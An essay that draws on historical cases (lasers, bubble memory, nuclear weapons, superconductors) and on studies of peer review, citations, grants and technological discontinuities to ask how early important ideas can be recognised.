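Einstein described in 1916 how light of the right colour can make an atom in a high-energy state release a second, identical packet of light. To build a laser, you need a material in which more atoms are in the high-energy state than in the low-energy one, and mirrors that send the light back through it many times. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow worked out such a design in 1957 and 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in California in May 1960.

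Rosenberg's account of the early doubts comes from Townes, who wrote in 1968 that Bell's patent department "at first refused" to patent the idea, because light had never mattered to communications. Townes may well have remembered this correctly, but the refusal can't have lasted long. Bell's lawyers filed the application in July 1958, less than a year after he began work on the design, under the title *Masers and Maser Communications System*. ("Maser" was the name of an earlier device that did the same with microwaves.)

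Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, had similar ideas and had a notary stamp his notebook in November 1957. In his notes from 1957 to 1959, he mentioned uses in communication, measuring instruments, radar and nuclear fusion. Maiman also told reporters about several uses in July 1960, including communication and medicine. But his assistant Irnee D'Haenens joked that the laser was a solution looking for a problem, and *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's paper.

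The joke was fair for several years, at least in telephony. The best glass fibres of the early 1960s lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, so each ten metres let through only a tenth of the light. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that purer glass could cut the loss to 20 decibels per kilometre, which leaves 1% of the light after a kilometre, and the glass company Corning achieved this in 1970. Rosenberg reports that the best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and that the first optical-fibre one carried 40,000 in 1988. By then lasers also read compact discs and repaired detached retinas.

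### Magnetic bubble memory

Bell Labs had similar hopes for another invention that came to little. A magnetic field at right angles to the surface of certain thin magnetic crystals shrinks the regions magnetised in the opposite direction into tiny cylinders, which look like bubbles under a microscope. A second, rotating field moves them along a track of metal shapes. If a bubble stands for a 1 and a gap for a 0, the crystal can store data with no moving parts and keep it when the power is off.

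Andrew Bobeck, an engineer who had worked on earlier magnetic memories, published the idea of bubble memory in 1967 in an article that already covered "device applications". In 1975 he and two colleagues called bubbles *An Emerging New Memory Technology* in the title of a review. Many people outside Bell Labs agreed. Texas Instruments sold a portable terminal with bubble memory in 1977, and Intel introduced a chip that held a million bits in 1979. Engineers widely expected such chips to replace small disk drives.

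But a year after Intel's chip, the first small hard disk from the company now called Seagate held about forty times as much data. Ordinary memory chips were also getting cheaper every year. Texas Instruments and several other manufacturers left the bubble memory business in 1981. Bubble memory survived for a while in military equipment and factory machines, where dust and vibration ruin disks, until flash memory replaced it.

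Bobeck understood his device well, and it did what he said it would. He had also identified a real need, since billions of people now carry solid-state memory that keeps its data without power, though it uses a different technology. But he could not judge from the laboratory how quickly the competition would improve.

### Did makers see the principle and miss the use?

| Invention | Depth seen at the time | Use seen at the time | Outcome |
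|---|---|---|---|
| Separate condenser | Keep the cylinder hot and condense elsewhere (1769 patent) | Cheaper pumping, some rotary power | Pumps, then mills |
| Wright control system | Balance as the main problem (1900 letter) | Military scouting (1905 letter) | Scouting, then bombing and transport |
| Chain reaction | Neutrons that multiply (1934 patent) | Power and explosives | Both, with an element he had not settled on |
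| Transistor | New principle, partly misunderstood (1948 press release) | Replacing vacuum tubes | Replaced them, then transformed computing |
| Laser | Amplifying light (1957 notes, 1958 patent) | Communication, measurement, fusion | Communication and many unforeseen uses |
| Bubble memory | New way to store and move data (1967 article) | Replacing disks | A few specialised uses |

The pattern in Rosenberg's examples only half fits these inventions. In all six cases the makers recognised a new principle and could state it in a sentence or two, but in every case except bubble memory they also named a use that turned out to be real. They were less good at foreseeing how large that use would become, and what other industries would do with the device. For example, nobody working on lasers in 1958 seems to have been thinking about using them to play recorded music.

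Some of Rosenberg's own cases fit the pattern better. Guglielmo Marconi developed radio for private messages between ships and shore stations, and did not foresee broadcasting. Howard Aiken, who built some of the first large computers, said as late as 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if one design suited both differential equations and department-store bills. But Alexander Graham Bell does not fit, although Rosenberg calls him myopic because his 1876 telephone patent was titled *Improvement in Telegraphy*. In 1878 Bell wrote to investors describing cables that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, which is how telephone networks came to work.

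Physicists still study how to store data by moving magnetic regions along a track, so Bobeck may have been right that bubble memory used a good principle. Someone who judged the transistor and bubble memory by how deep their makers thought they were would have had equal reason to expect each to become important, and would have been right only about the transistor.

### Rosenberg's argument about complementary inventions

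Rosenberg thinks that better judgement would not have helped much, because a new technology usually arrives in a primitive form and its value depends on improvements that nobody has made yet. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, saw little demand for computers in the late 1940s. Rosenberg thinks he may have been about right for machines like ENIAC, which filled a large room and had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, but he was wrong about what computers would become.

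An invention's value also depends on other inventions. To see what the laser would do for telephones, Bell's lawyers would have needed to foresee usable optical fibres, which did not yet exist. An invention's value can also depend on changes to whole buildings. Dynamos were available in the early 1880s, but even in 1910 only a quarter of American factories used electric power. Factories had to rearrange their machines before electricity helped much, and the gains in productivity only became clear in the 1920s.

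Competing technologies can also remove an invention's value. Shipbuilders made some of their greatest improvements to wooden sailing ships between 1850 and 1880, as iron steamships threatened to replace them. Communications satellites looked very promising until optical fibres improved in the 1980s. Bubble memory similarly lost to disks and chips, although it was the newer technology.

Rosenberg concludes that "ignorance" is often a better word than "uncertainty", because people deciding about a new technology don't have even roughly informative odds. He grants that Marconi understood the technical basis of wireless, but says that foreseeing its uses was a very different matter. His argument is about significance, and it is compatible with makers recognising depth early. But he defines a major innovation by the further innovations and investment it brings about, which a maker can't observe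 in advance.

A maker who can't list an invention's uses may still have reason to expect some, as with the wheel. If a use needs three other inventions, and each independently has an even chance of arriving in time, the use has a 1/8 chance of working out. If the idea has 20 such possible uses, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works out is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. The maker would then be right to expect something important and wrong about most of the details. These numbers are made up, and Rosenberg could fairly reply that no inventor knows the real ones. But the calculation suggests one reason the laser did better than bubble memory. The laser's possible uses in surgery, surveying and telephones depended on different things. Almost every use of bubble memory depended on whether it could store data more cheaply than its rivals, so nearly all of them failed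 together.

Rosenberg repeats a story in which Michael Faraday predicts that electromagnetic induction will be important. A politician asks what it is good for, and Faraday replies that he doesn't know, but that the government will tax it someday. No record of the conversation seems to survive from Faraday's lifetime, so the story is weak evidence of what he said at the time.

### How far six cases can take us

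Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose very important innovations. Five of the six inventions above are also famous because they were very important. Even if makers had recognised all five insights in a random sample, the true recognition rate could be as low as 55%, since at that rate they would recognise all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). These five are not a random sample. Szilard's 1934 letter is well known because chain reactions turned out to work, and libraries keep the papers of inventors who succeeded.

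We can't learn from Einstein's letter to Habicht or Wilbur Wright's letter of October 1902 how often such confidence is misplaced. Bubble memory is the only failure among these examples, and even that failure is famous and had a large company behind it.

Anyone who fills in a table like the one above already knows how the inventions turned out. Watt's clause about turning a shaft seems important because we know mills later bought his engines, just as the officers' caution seemed important to students who had read that the British won. A fairer test would give the original documents to readers who don't know what happened, mix in similar documents from failed inventions, and ask which inventors had found a deep insight. This would be hard to do with the steam engine because most readers know it succeeded.

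## How often do others miss an important advance when it appears?

The US War Department misread the Wright brothers' offer, and *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's paper on the first laser. We can't estimate from such stories how often outsiders miss an important advance, because few people record the times a referee accepted an important paper. An estimate requires studies that start with all the papers, grants or patents from some period and track what happened to them.

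### Nobel laureates and their rejection letters

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), Campanario searched the memoirs, lectures and interviews of Nobel laureates in science. He found 24 whose prize-winning work had met resistance from editors or referees, and 19 whose discoveries other scientists had doubted. *Nature* at first rejected Paul Lauterbur's paper on magnetic resonance imaging. Both *Nature* and *Science* turned down an early report of the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way to copy DNA.

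By 2008 more than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine, so 24 is less than 5% of them. The true share is probably higher, since many laureates never wrote about their rejections. But even an exact share wouldn't measure how good reviewers are. Suppose a journal rejects 90% of what it receives. Reviewers who made those rejections at random would reject about 90% of the future Nobel papers too, so rejecting only half of them would show a lot of skill. To judge reviewers, we would need to know how many such papers they accepted straight away and how often they rejected ordinary ones. Campanario says his sample is too unsystematic to generalise from.

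Some of his cases have little to do with recognition. In 1937 *Nature* told Hans Krebs that it had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold his report on the citric acid cycle until the backlog cleared. Krebs sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's improved method for separating proteins because it was too "physical". When a different journal printed the paper, Tiselius was "flooded with letters", so his field immediately recognized the advance that the first journal had missed.

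In 1965 the *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on a faster form of magnetic resonance because the editors thought it wasn't original enough. The method hits a sample with all the radio frequencies in one pulse instead of sweeping through them slowly. Ernst later said that he and his co-author also hadn't foreseen that it would revolutionise their field.

### Papers that nobody cites for years

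A rejection usually delays a paper by some months. Delayed recognition, in which a field ignores a work for years and then finds it important, is a more serious miss because the whole field has had the chance to read it. Allan Cormack published the mathematics behind the CT scanner in two papers in a well-known physics journal, in 1963 and 1964. Together they received seven citations before 1973.

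In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) examined the 450,000 research and review articles that a large citation index listed for 1980. They counted the papers that other researchers rarely cited in the first five years but cited heavily in the next fifteen, with at least 50 citations, or ten times what was typical for the journal. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000. One of them explained why crystals of gallium nitride glow yellow. It had two citations by 1992 but received 20 to 30 a year from 1996.

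That share is a little misleading, because most of the 450,000 papers never became important. The better comparison is with the papers that did. If one in fifty became highly cited, which is a guess, there were 9,000 such papers, and the field had overlooked still only about 0.7% of them. Glänzel and Garfield concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

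Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They examined 22 million papers from more than a century and found that delayed recognition is "not exceptional". They didn't want to choose a cut-off for how long a paper has to be ignored, so they gave every paper a score. Take the number of citations a paper received in its first year, *c*₀, and in its best year, *c*ₘ, which came *t*ₘ years after publication. Draw a straight line between the two points:

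ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) *t*/*t*ₘ

For each year up to the best one, measure how far the paper's actual citations *c*ₜ fell below the line, and divide by *c*ₜ (or by 1, if *c*ₜ is zero). The sum is the paper's "beauty coefficient":

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations for nine years and 20 in the tenth scores 90, but it would score 9 if it had received five in each of the first nine years.

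The scores vary smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so no natural line separates ordinary papers from neglected ones. The growth of science alone doesn't explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas some real physics papers score above 1,700.

Both results can be right because they answer different questions. Glänzel and Garfield counted the papers that passed a high threshold. Ke and colleagues tested whether papers above any such threshold form a distinct group, and found that they don't. Their top 1%, over 200,000 papers, starts at a score of about 33, which a paper can reach with nine years without citations followed by a best year of only eight. Such a paper started late, but that hardly makes it a neglected masterpiece. The two studies also covered different lengths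 of time. Glänzel and Garfield followed papers for twenty years, while many of the top papers in the larger study took more than fifty to gain attention.

Few papers first gain attention that late. Van Raan (2015) notes in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that a deeply ignored paper's chance of being noticed falls steeply the longer it goes without attention.

A high score doesn't always mean people missed something. The paper that introduced Fisher's exact test has a high score, although statisticians knew the test well long before the citations took off. Other papers became important only because of later developments. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide, and Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 2007. Physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and graphite oxide is a convenient starting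 material for making it. Chemists in 1958 hadn't overlooked anything they could have used. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, so the first people to read a paper were often not the ones who would need it.

Whether a paper counts as neglected also depends on the measure of significance. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the same score for about 850,000 papers twice, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. Inventors may be using a paper that scientists ignore, or the reverse.

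### What journal reviewers miss

Reviewers have a harder job than the field as a whole, because they have to judge an idea before anyone else has tried it. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and a total of 808 were eventually published there or elsewhere. The decisions were sensible on the whole. Manuscripts that editors rejected without outside review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers with better reviews were cited more than those with worse ones. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

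The journals accepted so few manuscripts that they could easily have missed all of the top 14 by chance. If they had picked 62 of the 808 papers at random, they would have caught one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all of them about one time in three. So the result doesn't show that editors are hostile to outstanding work, but it does suggest that the skill they showed with ordinary manuscripts helped them little at the very top, especially since a paper in a famous medical journal gets extra readers and should have had a better chance of reaching the top 14. Siler and colleagues think that methods that raise the average quality of what a journal prints may also make it more likely to reject unconventional work. An editor may also reject an excellent paper because it belongs in a specialist journal.

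Citation counts partly reflect where a paper appears, which makes rejected papers look worse than they are. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this bias by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that finally published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as that journal's median paper, so reviewers can spot weak work.

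### When two committees read the same papers

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers by giving a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In the first test, in 2014, both committees reviewed 166 papers. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

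Seven years later, the organisers of that test compared reviewers' quality scores with how often other researchers had cited the conference's papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that for the 414 accepted papers, the scores had a correlation of 0.05 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

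Accepted papers all have fairly good scores, and a correlation shrinks when the scores hardly differ. Reviewers were also scoring quality, including rigour, and a rigorous paper may interest very few people. But on the 2014 form, reviewers also rated significance separately, by saying whether a paper might have a major impact on part of the community or was unlikely to have much impact. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers are easier to build on.

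In the second, larger test, in 2021, two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. As in 2014, another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The committees also picked a few papers to highlight with talks or short presentations. One committee chose 29 of the 882 papers and the other chose 25. Only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. If an insight stands out to any expert who reads it, the lists should have overlapped much more. In many years, though, a random tenth of the submissions may contain no such paper, and the organisers chose partly for broad appeal, which is a matter of taste.

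Agreement between the two committees doesn't measure whether their decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by counting references. They even see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because the next committee may accept an unusual paper that one committee dislikes.

### The same grants, two verdicts

Grant reviewers have less to go on than journal reviewers because they judge work that nobody has done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by a percentile score on which 0 is best. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers among the most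 cited 1% of their year. The reviewers apparently saw differences in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the differences in how productive the grants were. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 led to no citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of the group, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery.

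The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation between grants is 574 citations, thirteen times as much. An average difference of 44 is unmistakable across 100,000 grants, but almost impossible to detect when choosing between two proposals. An agency that funds thousands of projects can therefore reasonably use such scores, but they are of very little help to a researcher deciding whether one particular idea is deep. Fang and colleagues did find that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, so reviewers may be able to recognise a few exceptional proposals.

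Neither study can show what happened to the applications that the NIH refused. Campanario's collection includes one of them. In 1980 Mario Capecchi proposed to test whether researchers could change a chosen gene in mammalian cells. Reviewers rejected the idea because they thought the new DNA was too unlikely to insert at the right place in the genome. He went ahead anyway, and when he applied again in 1984 with good evidence that it worked, the same panel's report began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

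### Do unusual papers start slowly?

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested whether outsiders are particularly slow to recognise unusual work. They looked at which journals each research article published in 2001 cited, using a large database. A pair of journals counted as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both, and it counted for more if the two were rarely cited alongside the same other journals. A paper's novelty was the total over its new pairs.

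Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, this disadvantage disappears after about three years, and from the fourth year on highly novel papers are more likely to be among the most cited. Moderately novel papers need at least nine years to get clearly ahead. Novel papers do no better than the rest in their home field, and their extra citations come from other fields, as they do for papers with delayed recognition.

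Researchers report on Social Science Space that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the most cited 1% in the long run. That raises a paper's chance from about 1% to about 1.4%. Novel papers were also more likely to end up with very few citations. An evaluator who is cautious about an unusual paper is therefore usually right, but evaluators who are always cautious will miss a disproportionate share of the most cited papers.

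The measure uses some hindsight. To leave out trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. A reader in 2001 couldn't have known which pairs would be reused. The researchers report checking whether this choice affected their main results, but the headline figures still count only reused pairs.

### Investors, patent texts and early warnings

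Investors have money at stake when they judge an invention, and share prices reflect their judgment at the time. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) used share prices to estimate the value of nearly two million patents that American companies received between 1926 and 2010. The patent office announces new patents on a fixed day each week, so the researchers could measure how a company's shares moved just after the announcement. They estimated statistically how much of the movement was due to the patent rather than other news, then scaled the result up because investors had already expected many of the applications to succeed.

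Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and news of its patents raises that value by 0.1%, or $10 million. If investors had already thought there was a 56% chance of success, the share price already included 56% of the patents' value. The $10 million is then the remaining 44%, so the patents are worth about $23 million in total. If the company received four patents that day, each is assigned a quarter of this total.

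Patents that investors valued more later received more citations from other patents. Each additional citation was associated with a value 0.1% to 3.2% higher, depending on the method of calculation, so ten extra citations went with a value 1% to about 37% higher. Investors therefore see something, but it is hard to say how much of it is the importance of the idea. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor advance can be very valuable if it keeps competitors out. Investors also know which companies tend to do good research. Patents granted to one company on the same day all get the same value, so the method can't show whether anyone could tell a deep one from the rest. Most companies also apply for a patent long before they receive it, so the price change isn't really a first impression.

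Bryan Kelly, Matt Taddy and two of the same economists later developed a measure that uses only the words in patents (*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, 2021). They define an important patent as one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. To score a patent, they divide its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. Similarity depends on shared terms, with more weight given to terms that were rare when the inventor applied. The measure works well for historians because it covers the nineteenth century, when patents seldom cited each other. On the day of the application, however, a reader can calculate only the similarity to earlier patents, which shows whether the patent is unusual. It takes years to find out whether later patents resemble it.

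James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to shorten that wait (*Learning on Knowledge Graph Dynamics Provides an Early Warning of Impactful Research*, 2021). They trained a program called DELPHI to predict which biotechnology papers would be in the top 5% five years after publication, by a measure based on the network of citations. It used information about each paper's authors and journal, and how the network around the paper grew at first. In a test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 technologies that experts had named seminal.

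A test on 20 known successes can't show how often the program raises false alarms. Its data contained about 1.7 million papers. If it flagged 5% of them, it flagged about 85,000, and almost none of those were seminal. Such forecasts may also come true because people believe them. If a program has learned that papers from famous laboratories do well, it will recommend those laboratories, and funders who follow its recommendations will help them do well again. And since the program learns partly from how other researchers first respond to a paper, its results are weaker evidence of what an expert could see in the paper itself.

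### How much is visible, and when?

A correlation between papers' scores and their citations is easier to picture as the chance of correctly picking which of two papers will be cited more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. If scores and the logarithm of citations roughly follow bell curves, always choosing the paper with the better score is right with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

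| Judgement | Correlation with later citations | Right about which of two does better |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 quality score, accepted papers | 0.05 | 52% |
| NIH score, grants at 20 or better | 0.09 | 53% |
| NeurIPS 2014 impact score, accepted papers | 0.16 | 55% |
| NeurIPS 2014 quality score, rejected papers | 0.22 | 57% |
| NeurIPS 2014 reviewers' confidence, accepted papers | 0.25 | 58% |

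The grant figure is the roughest, because Fang and colleagues didn't use logarithms, but their own method gave a similar answer, 54%. All these comparisons are within groups of papers or grants that reviewers had already sorted. Someone comparing a random submission with a random accepted paper would do better, since reviewers are good at removing weak work. But telling a hack from an insight mostly means choosing among things that work, and an informed reader with only the paper seems to choose correctly between 50% and 60% of the time. Authors who ranked their own ICML papers did somewhat better than reviewers, but were also often wrong.

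Important advances are much easier to recognize three to five years later. By then, most of the papers that will be highly cited already have a good number of citations, and strongly delayed recognition affects perhaps one in a hundred of them. Recognition improves because other people have tried the idea and anyone can see whether it helped them, not because experts have become wiser. This is encouraging for a research group that hopes to copy the best ideas of others, but less useful if the group needs to know in the first month which of its own ideas to keep secret.

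The five-year figure probably makes recognition look better than it is. Researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, so if one of two equally good papers gets more citations early on, it can stay ahead for that reason alone. The studies also didn't measure depth.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, the best-known case of delayed recognition, gained attention in 1900 because other botanists had reached similar results and then found his paper. An important idea that nobody ever cited or rediscovered would look the same in the data as one that deserved to be forgotten, so no count of missed advances can include it.

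## Did the largest jumps in technology come from deep ideas?

Citations show how much attention an advance received. Engineers can often measure an advance more directly, by how fast a ship sails or how much energy a kilogram of explosive releases, and these figures occasionally jump. If the largest jumps usually came from deep ideas, people who saw one could infer a deep insight right away, without waiting years to see what others built on it.

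### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has looked for such leaps in the history of technology. It calls them discontinuities and measures them in years of earlier progress. As AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains, you take the average rate of progress *r* up to the last record, divide the new gain by it, and subtract the years that really passed. If the record was *x*₁ in year *t*₁ and *x*₂ in year *t*₂, the size of the jump is

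*D* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a good example of a large jump. By 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material did this was about 35 kelvin, and the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years instead of one, so YBCO put the record 140 years ahead of the trend.

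After 1987 the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same 58 kelvin would have counted as a jump of only about nine years. A jump's size in years therefore depends as much on how slow earlier progress was as on how large the improvement was.

Where earlier progress looks exponential, the researchers extrapolate an exponential curve instead of a straight line. They also needed to exclude leaps in sparse or erratic records, where a large deviation is less surprising. AI Impacts (2019) calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged, without using a formula, that it clearly departed from an established trend.

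*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The last column of the table below sorts them roughly by cause.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Money and will |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Threshold, money and will |
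| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Money and will |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Threshold, money and will |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Money and will |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Design theory, money |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physical principle |
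| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

These ten events came from 38 trends, 12 of which (32%) contained at least one such jump. But the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain one. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. So 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

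To get a fairer estimate of how common large jumps are, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those 12, or 8% of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. He relied mostly on the Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he warned that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. The sample also leaves out technologies too obscure to have a written history. Still, large jumps don't seem to be extremely rare, though most technologies don't have them.

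### Could anyone have seen them coming?

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham estimated that a bomb with five kilograms of uranium-235 would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, but because they understood the principle, they correctly predicted, five years early, an enormous jump that nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

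The superconductors surprised theorists, because the standard theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM found it at around that limit in a copper-oxide ceramic, a kind of material few people had thought to try. By AI Impacts' measure, their discovery was a jump of only 26 years. YBCO came a few months later, after Paul Chu's group noticed that squeezing the first ceramic raised the temperature at which it superconducts, and replaced one of its elements with a smaller one to get a similar effect. The larger jump, of 140 years, therefore came from a variation on a more original idea. By the time YBCO was found, many laboratories expected the record to rise further.

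The flight of 1919 needed no new idea. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther every year since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing, the record reflected sixteen years of progress at once. Grace points out that the Wrights' first machine was about as fast as an ocean liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. People saw this jump coming, since the *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for the crossing before the war.

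The intercontinental missile had to produce a jump, and a little mechanics shows why. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air and the curve of the earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance *d* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is *v*/√2, which works out as

*u* = √(*g* *d*/2)

For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, the lowest launch speed that will get a rocket's payload across, *u*, is roughly 3.6 kilometres per second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record of Atlantic crossings, from 1945, flew at 288 knots, so a rocket launched at *u* must beat the old record more than twentyfold. Grace remarks that anyone who watched rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have forecast the jump, because the range rockets were approaching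 implied the speed. The engineers who built the Soviet R-7 did not need to forecast it, because they were designing for that range.

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had a general reason for building big. A ship's capacity grows with the cube of its length, while the resistance of the water grows more like the square, so a larger ship can carry enough coal for a longer voyage. He was right, but the ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if one extends an ordinary exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one extends the accelerating growth of earlier warships.

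In 1918 the German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 120 kilometres away, sending shells some 42 kilometres up. The gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, and its shells carried a small charge. Its purpose was to frighten people. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. If so, nobody could have predicted it from technical insight, though someone who knew the German army's plans might have.

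Telegraph engineers already knew how to send messages over land, and the Atlantic cables mostly required money and the persistence of the businessman Cyrus Field, who seems to have led all five attempts. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was two thousand years' worth of progress for a short message, but a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

### Large jumps and deep ideas

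At most three of the ten jumps depended directly on a new understanding of how something works, and the third is doubtful. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span, with a deck much thinner than engineers had thought safe. Its design relied on a theory from the 1880s about how a heavy cable stiffens a bridge. Leon Moisseiff, who developed the theory for large American bridges, later used it to justify an even more slender deck at Tacoma Narrows, and the wind destroyed that bridge in 1940. The theory was sound for steady loads but did not cover the twisting that wind can cause.

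Deep or celebrated ideas can also arrive without a jump in technology. Grace found that penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective drug, although patients hated it. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in that contest.

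Jumps are also more common in measures that few people care about. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and 0.7 in all other measures. Perhaps an ambitious person can easily break a record that nobody else is trying to break, while the easy gains are already gone in measures that many people are trying to improve.

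One reason to take a jump seriously as a sign of an insight is that, of the 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had such a change at the same time as a discontinuity. A new class of materials or machines sets a record and also gives people something to keep improving. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and it has clear exceptions. After the great pyramids, nobody built higher for almost four thousand years, though an observer in Egypt in 2500 BC would have had good reason to expect taller buildings.

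### When small improvements add up to more

Studies of single industries have mostly found that the big steps matter less than the improvements that follow. In 1958 the economist John Enos reported that introducing four new oil-refining processes had reduced costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and later improvements to them by 4.5%.

One of the processes was fluid catalytic cracking, which breaks heavy oil into petrol. Refiners blow oil vapour through a fine powder until the powder flows like a liquid. It can then circulate between the reactor and a second vessel, which burns off the carbon that clogs it. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, this was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. Its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of which matched the genius of the original concept. Someone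 judging it by its first-year performance would have had no reason to think it special.

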